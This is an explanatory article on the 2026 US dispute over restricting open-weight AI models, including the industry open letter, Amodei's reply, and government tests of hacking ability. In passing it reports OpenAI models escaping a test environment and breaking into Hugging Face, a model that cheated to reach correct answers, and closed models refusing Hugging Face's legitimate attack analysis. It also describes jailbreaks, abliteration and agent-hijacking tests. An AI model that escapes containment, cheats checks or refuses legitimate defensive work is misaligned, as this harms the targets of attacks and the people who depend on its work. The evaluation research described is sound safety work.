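# Restricting open-weight AI models, and encouraging responsible open development instead

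## Open-weight models and the dispute over restricting them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers use the model over the internet. The most capable models are closed. Open ones are some months behind, and most of the good ones now come from China, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Developers cannot take back weights once they have published them, so people have argued since 2023 about whether governments should restrict such releases, and the dispute reached the White House in July 2026.

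### From training to modified copies

A language model begins as a huge set of random numbers arranged in a network. In training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts each number slightly to reduce it. After trillions of words, the network can continue almost any text fluently. Developers then train it further on worked examples and graded answers, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. When training ends, the numbers stop changing, and the developer has a set of files containing them.

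Those files can fit on an ordinary external drive, even for a very large model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which is a little over four bits per weight. Moonshot AI recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI's arithmetic, so most people who use K3 rent it from a company that hosts a copy. On the day the weights appeared on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, Willison counted seven hosting firms already selling access, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Smaller open models run on a laptop or a phone, without involving anyone but the user.

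Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on a smaller set of data, such as a few thousand legal documents or recordings of a firm's best customer calls. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. It can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. People upload their modified versions, others modify those, and the original developer has no control over any of this.

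Distillation makes a new model from an existing one without using the existing model's weights. The developer sends a large number of prompts to a stronger "teacher" model, collects the answers and trains a "student" model to reproduce them. According to Axios, in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the student picks up much of the teacher's behaviour without the same training, and runs faster and more cheaply. Labs routinely distil their own models, but a competitor can also do it through the paid interface that ordinary customers use, so keeping weights secret does not fully prevent others from copying a model's abilities.

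### Degrees of openness

Companies use the word "open" for several different arrangements. Customers of closed models see only the models' answers, though some closed developers will fine-tune a model on a customer's data without handing over the weights. Other models have open weights but come with licences that restrict their use. Under K3's licence, a business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Willison gives Moonshot credit for calling this "open weight" and never "open source". DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss have standard permissive licences with no such clause.

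Open-source AI involves releasing much more than the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which has long maintained the accepted definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) calls for the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, in which the developer releases code, tooling and either the training data or a thorough, auditable account of it. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the institute's director, James Landay, describes releasing weights alone as "open distribution" rather than an open model.

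He argues that weights do not reveal how a model was made. Nobody can tell from K3's 2.8 trillion weights which documents the developer collected, which it threw out, in what order it trained the network on the rest, or how graders scored the network's answers. An outsider would need all of that information, along with the training code and a very large computing budget, to rebuild K3. This is a serious loss for science. For example, researchers cannot trace a model's cultural assumptions back to the data that produced them, and have to guess their source from the model's behaviour.

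People who hold today's open weights can use a model but can't build its successor. This limit matters less to the dispute over restriction than one might expect, because a person can misuse a model without rebuilding it. It does ease one old fear. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* recalls that in 2016, critics of OpenAI's original plan to publish everything imagined that anyone who held a released model could become a frontier lab.

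### From Llama to Kimi K3

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone posted the files publicly, and Meta could no longer control who had access. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial use, and developers produced thousands of modified versions.

For the next year and a half, the leading open models were mostly American or European. Then in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, then the best-known model of that kind, and anyone could download it for free. On 27 January, Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. OpenAI had published no language-model weights since GPT-2 in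 2019, but in August 2025 it released gpt-oss, a pair of open models much less capable than its best closed ones.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised to release the weights by the 27th. The company said K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models in its comparison. British and American government testers placed its hacking skills significantly below the frontier. Still, people in Washington noticed that a free download had come close to products that American companies were selling at premium prices.

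### July 2026

*The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that American officials had made four attempts to act against Chinese open models in the previous year. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect have required Americans to get a licence to access the labs' models. It also circulated draft rules under its supply-chain powers. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning. The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four attempts, but some of them had left by July 2026.

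K3 revived the idea of restrictions. The fullest account is from the New York Times, as summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles debated for weeks how far to intervene. The options included sanctions, a blacklist for makers of Chinese open models and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. These reports rely on unnamed officials, though a fair number of them. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, adds that Beijing was apparently considering its own export limits on Chinese AI, including open-weight models.

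In public, the administration defended open models in general but threatened Moonshot, the maker of the best one, over distillation. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through covert distillation on an industrial scale. In the same post, he called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation. Bessent wrote that for such theft "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", Axios reported.

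The industry took the threat of a ban seriously. In June the Commerce Department had used an export-control order to force Anthropic to take two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, completely offline. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thinks that episode alone made worry about a ban reasonable.

On Friday 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and the Linux Foundation. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, shared the letter in his first post on X (Lichtenberg, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, 2026), and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also shared it. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Willison put the number of signatories at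 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft put it above 270 a day later (cited in EconoTimes, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, 2026). The longer list includes Amazon but not Anthropic.

That Monday, Moonshot published K3's weights as promised. Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that wants regulators to treat open models as defensive assets. Late that evening, Anthropic posted its chief executive Dario Amodei's reply to the letter.

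Much of the commentary then turned to motives. Every party had one, though motives do little to show whether the arguments are right. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models. Companies that build products on other firms' models want those models to be cheap. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and both were preparing to go public. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, had already accused "the leading closed labs" of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, did not fully believe any of them. OpenAI's motive is the hardest to explain. The Times reported that it had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, yet it signed the letter. Forlini guesses that it feared a government that decides which models a company may offer.

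### The letter's case

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every small task. Its signatories also argue that when many organisations can adapt and deploy strong models, competition spreads from model developers to clouds, chips and applications, and prices fall. They add that a business can keep its data in-house, adapt the model to its needs and avoid depending on a single supplier.

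The signatories devote the most space to security. They grant that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of a model once they release it, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect. They add that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a handful of them concentrates the risk in a few points of failure.

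The letter leaves out a recent example of defenders needing a model they control. Earlier that month, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with two closed models, Claude Opus and Fable, but Brookings recounts that they refused much of the work because their guardrails classified it as hacking. Hugging Face finished the job with open models on its own machines. The attack also shows how much damage a capable model can do, and the models responsible were closed.

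The signatories want policymakers to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, along with shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also ask policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with theft, and to deal with unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial measures.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei opens by denying the charge: "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agrees with the letter about access, customer control and, at least for some uses, competition. He objects to a ban on Chinese models because it would address neither of the two things he fears.

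He worries most that an authoritarian government, above all China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or for repression at home. Whether such a model has open weights is irrelevant to this danger, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given directly to the army. He worries next about misuse in cyber and biological attacks, and about models with serious alignment problems, which pursue aims their makers did not intend. He thinks open weights are potentially riskier here, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw a release. But a rule against American businesses using Chinese models would not address these risks, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

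He makes three proposals instead:

- **Chip controls.** The United States should sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and should crack down on smuggling. More capable models take more computing power, and China makes few advanced chips itself, so Amodei regards this as the most direct way to keep it behind.
- **Action against industrial-scale distillation.** Distillation takes far less computing than training from scratch and so partly cancels out the chip controls. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it.
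- **Mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.** Developers would have to test for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. To work, he concedes, the testing would have to be global and include China, which he considers possible because Beijing has no interest in AI-built bioweapons either.

Amodei rejects the claims that publishing weights necessarily helps people build safeguards and that defenders necessarily come out ahead of attackers when everyone can get hold of a powerful model. He considers it "at least as likely" that attackers would come out ahead. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years even when it goes well. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* newsletter gives much the same answer to the letter.

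Amodei's word "necessarily" makes the letter sound bolder than it is. The signatories write that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. They say that defenders need strong models, not that defenders gain more than attackers do. Amodei could also be right about viruses and the letter right about software, where a defender can sometimes ship a fix within hours. The main disagreement is over what to do before the risks are known. The signatories would let releases go ahead and tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei would have the developer test first.

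### Four positions under one word

In July, people used "the ban" to refer to at least four different proposals, and someone can support one of them and oppose the others.

The broadest proposal is to ban open weights as a class, at least for large models. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found modern AI, has called for this. In *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*, Balakrishnan and McIntyre quote him likening the release of big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack. Few others have publicly supported a ban. When Astral Codex Ten looked for the leader of the anti-open side in August 2026, nobody accepted the label, and most AI safety organisations had stayed neutral. The blog is neutral for tactical reasons. It expects criminals to use open models to hack people, after which the public will demand a ban. Campaigners who fight a strong coalition before then, it argues, will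 lose and have nothing left for other causes. This strategy only works if the first disaster is small, and the blog admits that AI might improve so fast at biological weapons that no small attack comes first. Even some people who want to stop frontier development altogether see no need to ban open weights. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) takes this position, and its author discloses working for a company that serves such models.

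A narrower view is that governments should restrict only dangerous models, whoever makes them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), from the European think tank CFG, proposes tiers that limit how openly a developer may release a model, based on its assessed risk. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls a general ban "a terrible idea" but would test open and closed models alike and outlaw those that fail, enforcing the rule through the big cloud companies and repositories such as Hugging Face. The usual objection is that testing an open model is pointless when users can strip its guardrails in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can remove guardrails from closed models too, by fine-tuning or distillation. They can, but the developer of a closed model can notice the fine-tuning and shut the account. Testing the open model with its guardrails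 already removed would answer the objection better.

Amodei also belongs in this group, despite what he says about bans. Mandatory testing has little force unless failing has consequences, and the obvious consequence for an open model is that its developer would be barred from releasing it. Astral Codex Ten similarly complains that Amodei praises open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" when the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year, and that he leaves readers to draw the conclusion themselves.

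Others would restrict only Chinese models. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Lutnick on 29 July asking for this. Cotton (2026) wants to extend federal bans on DeepSeek to more Chinese models and bar government contractors from using any of them. His reasons are hidden backdoors, which audits cannot reliably rule out, and growing American dependence on a rival's technology. He cites an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. His concerns differ from MacCarthy's, and his proposal would restrict different models. It would bar a contractor from using a modest Chinese model in its help-desk software, but would not restrict a far more dangerous American release. Cotton also wants the government to support the development of open models in the United States, so he does not oppose open weights in general.

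A final group, which includes Hedlin and the signatories of the July letter, would leave developers free to release their models and try to improve how they do it. The signatories ask for computing power and shared evaluation tools. Hedlin thinks the United States will cede the field to China unless it makes safer open-weight models a national priority. Landay at Stanford HAI would go further than the letter and have universities build leading models with open data and code.

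By the end of the summer, the administration's position was between those of the last two camps. After the outcry, it turned to making American models more competitive, according to the Times. In August it completed a framework for reviewing advanced models before release. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Separate negotiations continued over whether Americans may keep using Chinese open models.

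## Which safeguards are lost at release, and how capable open models are

Publishing a model's weights removes some of its safeguards and leaves others in place. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, distinguishes two kinds of safeguard in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Model-level safeguards are behaviours trained into the weights, such as refusing to help with a crime. System-level safeguards are those the developer runs around the model on its own servers. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model-level safeguards and can edit them, but does not get the system-level ones.

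### Safeguards around the model

The developer of a closed model can record every prompt and answer and search the records for misuse. This can reveal patterns that no single message would, such as a customer spending a week asking about one hospital's network. A person who runs a downloaded model on their own machine sends nothing to anyone. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which lists this privacy among the benefits of open weights. A hospital might choose an open model to protect patient records.

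Some monitoring survives release, because a company that hosts an open model can watch its customers as closely as a closed developer can. But a customer banned by one of Kimi K3's hosts can try another. Hosts also matter less as models shrink, because smaller models are easier for users to run themselves. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out a month after K3 and writes better attack code, has 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many as K3. At one byte per weight, it fits in the memory of a single server with eight accelerators, which a criminal group could buy or rent.

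Closed developers also use classifiers, which are small separate models that read each prompt or answer and block the dangerous ones. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, as Meta has done with its Llama models. A responsible host may run it, but users running the model themselves can leave it off.

Developers can use account bans and identity checks only when people need an account to use the model. Anthropic offers its Mythos models, which have fewer restrictions on hacking, only to vetted organisations. In August 2026, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai had promised to limit GLM-5.3's most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users in a "trusted access" programme. Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. It can control who uses those functions on its own service, but not on downloaded copies. Pogorelec (2026) reports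 in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of the tasks when the security firm Irregular tested the published weights on simulated attacks.

If someone finds a new way around a closed model's defences, the developer can change the classifier or retrain the model, and every customer gets the fix at once. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, so attackers will keep using the old one even as careful users update. This permanence also benefits businesses, which can build products on a model that no supplier can alter or discontinue.

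A developer can't withdraw an open model after release. An order like the one that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June could remove GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face and American hosts, but people who had already downloaded the files would still have them.

Safeguards that protect the user survive release much better than those that restrain the user. One example is resistance to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document, hoping that an AI agent working for someone else will read and obey them. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 in a simulated workspace, and none succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to keep inventing new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than other open models, though not as long as American closed ones. This resistance is in the weights, and people who run the model have no reason to train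 it out.

### Refusals trained into the weights

Trained refusals are the only safeguards restraining users that are released with the weights. AISI calls them "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the files. CAISI mentions abliteration, which edits a model to suppress its refusals, as one of several methods. These methods cost much less than the original training, and most users can download a copy that someone else has modified. Unrestricted copies of GLM-5.3 were circulating by the end of September, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026), an AI-written French summary of a report in The Decoder.

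An attacker often doesn't need a modified copy. CAISI wrote 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage or evading a victim's defences, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals, and even the most effective one tended to make the answers less detailed. But the model never refused during ten tasks that involved building exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software, although each task could run to 300 messages. It mostly refused requests that stated a malicious purpose, but an attacker can ask for an exploit without stating one. Security researchers also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is real, so a developer can't just train a model to refuse all such requests.

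CAISI ran these tests on unmodified weights and describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Safeguards on other models were no more effective. In the joint UK AISI/CAISI assessment of Kimi K3, published in July 2026, safeguards did not stop the model from attempting exploits or network attacks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, mostly ones that involved reverse engineering, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

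Anthropic compared the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open model, with those of its own Claude models in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells a competing product and picked the attacks, so the comparison deserves some suspicion, though the government results are consistent with it. The comparison fairly represents what an attacker would face with each model, but it reflects more than refusal training, because a closed model can have classifiers in front of it and a downloaded one has only the safeguards in its weights.

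### How closed models fail

Keeping weights private does not prevent misuse. Anthropic has reported that criminals used Claude to break into organisations and extort them, and that spies used it to run much of an espionage campaign. joshuasaxe181906's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites both cases as examples of what attackers could do privately with an open model of GLM-5.2's ability. The public knows about these attacks because Anthropic could see the traffic. If the attackers had run an open model on their own machines, investigators would have had to work backwards from the victims.

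Closed models can also be dangerous without a malicious customer, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. If a competitor distils a closed model, the resulting model may not have the original's safeguards.

Someone who stole a closed model's weights would have everything a downloader of an open model has, including freedom from monitoring and from later fixes. The leak of Meta's first LLaMA model shows how quickly restricted weights can spread, although Meta had shared those weights with a list of academics, and a frontier company's servers are a much harder target. Still, a closed model's security advantage lasts only as long as the company keeps intruders out. A government that stole a model would probably keep it to itself, while a published model is available to criminals and defenders alike.

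### AISI's study of July 2026

Losing a safeguard matters only if the model can do harm. AISI has tested the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023, and its July study was its first public estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. For that study, AISI tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways.

The first test consisted of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak cryptography. Eighteen were for technically minded people with little security knowledge, 25 for people with one to three years' experience, 19 for people with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex,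 which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was a cyber range, a simulated network that a model must attack from start to finish without help. AISI's main range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 computers on four connected networks. The model starts with a foothold inside and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and wasn't a frontier model even when it was released.

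AISI concluded that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind on hacking. Its earlier, unpublished tests had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro's result on the range falls outside the newer estimate, which fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits open models in general.

The open models also cost less to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. An attacker could make about 70 attempts on the range with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts would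 help only with steps the model sometimes completes.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to tune its set-up for them. It gives the range results less weight than the narrow-task results, since it has only a few ranges and can't tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing during a long task. The results cover only hacking, and a good score on the ranges doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-defended company, because the ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

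In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. The open model GLM-5.2 had matched models from before those jumps. A bigger uncertainty was whether an open developer could match the jumps themselves, and how long that would take.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the best closed models finished it in six or seven out of ten. The UK AISI and CAISI testers concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended business network by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to.

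K3 did less well on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. The test uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. A grading program runs the exploit and awards up to 16 points, with the lowest scores for only reaching the faulty code or crashing the program. An exploit earns all 16 if it achieves arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code they like on the target. K3 never achieved this, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

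Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. Japan's AI Safety Institute released its test results for the model on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the 41 flaws, with one attempt at each, while GLM-5.2 achieved it on none. Four weeks earlier, the institute had reported that such abilities had spread to open models to a limited extent.

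The table shows several testers' ExploitBench results as a share of the available points. Japan's figures and CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 come from 日本時事新聞, and the comparison with Mythos 5 comes from Baptista and Chen.

| Model | Weights | CAISI, alone or with AISI | Japan's AI Safety Institute | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Open | 21% and 24% | 21% | |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open | 32% | | |
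| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Open | about 61%, best of three tries | 52% | 54% |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% | 33% | |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Closed | 41% | | |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Closed | 57% | | |
| Mythos 5 | Closed | | | 78% |

CAISI's figure does not by itself put GLM-5.3 ahead of Mythos Preview, because counting the best of three tries raises a score. Anthropic's tests found GLM-5.3 nearly as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits, according to Le Fil IA, and a smaller version called Flash built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. On this skill, an open developer therefore took between four and five months to match the April jump. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

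The Japanese testers warn against reading too much into ExploitBench. They ran V8 by itself, without the sandbox that confines it in a real browser, so an attacker would need further exploits to take over someone's computer. The flaws were also public, so GLM-5.3 may have seen explanations of them, or even working exploits, during training. The test doesn't measure its ability to find new flaws.

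Irregular's tests in October were closer to a complete attack. The firm tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, which required it to choose a route through a network, coordinate steps that depend on each other and recover when something failed. It completed three at least once, moving from one compromised application to internal services, setting up its own connections between machines, and writing and repairing the scripts it needed to extract data. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular had first seen this kind of progress among closed models in GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

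### General ability and biology

The gap in general ability is also a matter of months. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests into one score. They found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI had put the lag at three months in October 2025, so the general gap grew slightly over roughly the period in which AISI saw the hacking gap shrink.

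CAISI's estimate is somewhat larger. It rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, a model six months older, on overall ability, and level with the four-month-old Opus 4.6 on hacking. To get these ratings, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives every model *i* an ability θᵢ and every task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

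pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimates the ability and difficulty values that best fit the actual results. For overall ability, those results came from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. CAISI then scales the ratings so that 400 more points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model rated 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time. The gap in months is the difference in release dates between an open model and the closed model with the same rating.

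The method lets CAISI compare models that took different tests, but it uses a single scale for all ability. A model that is excellent at one thing and poor at another therefore gets a middling rating that describes neither. K3's hacking rating is based only on ExploitBench, so its margin of error is wider than that of other models.

Much less is known about biology, where the worst outcomes could occur. CAISI put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2, which answered fewer of them than other Chinese models but far more than American ones, and in greater detail. CAISI graded the answers for compliance and detail but not correctness, so a detailed but useless answer would score as badly as a dangerous one. The test shows that GLM-5.2's refusals are weaker than those of American models, but not whether its answers would be useful.

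General science tests roughly indicate a model's knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, about the same as Opus 4.8 and within two points of Mythos Preview. On harder olympiad-style problems, it scored 75% and Mythos Preview scored 83%. Open models evidently have a great deal of scientific knowledge, but making a pathogen also takes laboratory technique and the ability to work out why an experiment failed, which neither test covers. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses AI risk, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", as quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A developer can only follow that advice in biology if someone measures the capability before release, and CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 did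 not measure it.

### Why estimates of the gap differ

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 is further behind than AISI estimated GLM-5.2 to be on most results, although GLM-5.3 is clearly better at hacking. Both estimates can be right because they use different tests.

The gap almost disappears on some tasks. On a high-school mathematics contest, GLM-5.2 scored 99% and GPT-5.5 100%, but the contest has become too easy to separate them. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 61% and GPT-5.5 78%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, whose tasks no developer could have included in training. The newer GLM-5.3 does seem to program well on tests from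 outside Z.ai too. KrASIA reports that it ranks second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software projects.

Even within hacking, results vary by skill. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but far behind at exploiting them. Some of its success at finding flaws may come from memorised code. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the firm examined. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even after Irregular told it not to. Closed models also rely on memorised code, so their scores are inflated too, though not necessarily by the same amount.

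How carefully a test is run matters as much as which test is chosen. When Japan's AI Safety Institute first ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3, the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, far below its predecessor. The testers were surprised, so they read the logs and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the grading program. They changed three settings that affected whether the model reasoned before answering and could see its earlier reasoning. When they ran the test again, the average rose to 8.34, ahead of Opus 4.8. If they had published the first result, they would have reported that the most dangerous open model yet was nearly harmless. They don't know which of the three settings made the difference.

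More computing time can also widen the gap between open and closed models. In a timed test by Z.ai, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181. After six hours, GLM-5.3 had completed 130 and Mythos 5 had completed 247. But when AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro still matched the same closed models as before.

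Attackers can give an open model better tools than the testers did, train it further on hacking or run it for weeks, and they can keep doing so for years after its release. The Japanese testers therefore say that failing to find an ability in an open model does not show that the model lacks it. A gap measured in the week of release is better read as an upper limit, at least for the open model's side of the comparison.

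The size of the gap also depends on the closed model chosen for comparison. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 beats Opus 4.8, roughly ties with Mythos Preview and loses badly to Mythos 5, so a writer can truthfully describe it as ahead, four months behind or far behind. The same lag in months can also represent different gaps in capability, because closed models improve in jumps. The average gap between open and closed models on Epoch AI's index is eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models about eight months apart, but Epoch AI puts the average lag at four months.

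The gap between open and closed models also depends on whether the closed model's safeguards are on. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the strongest of them. The companies used different tasks from CAISI, which may explain the disagreement. But CAISI also switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure the most they could do, and ordinary customers can't do that. If they ask for help writing an exploit, a closed model may block the request, while an open model won't. For that purpose, open models are less far behind than they were in CAISI's tests, and they are more useful wherever the closed model refuses to help.

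## How to estimate the harm and the defensive benefit that a release adds

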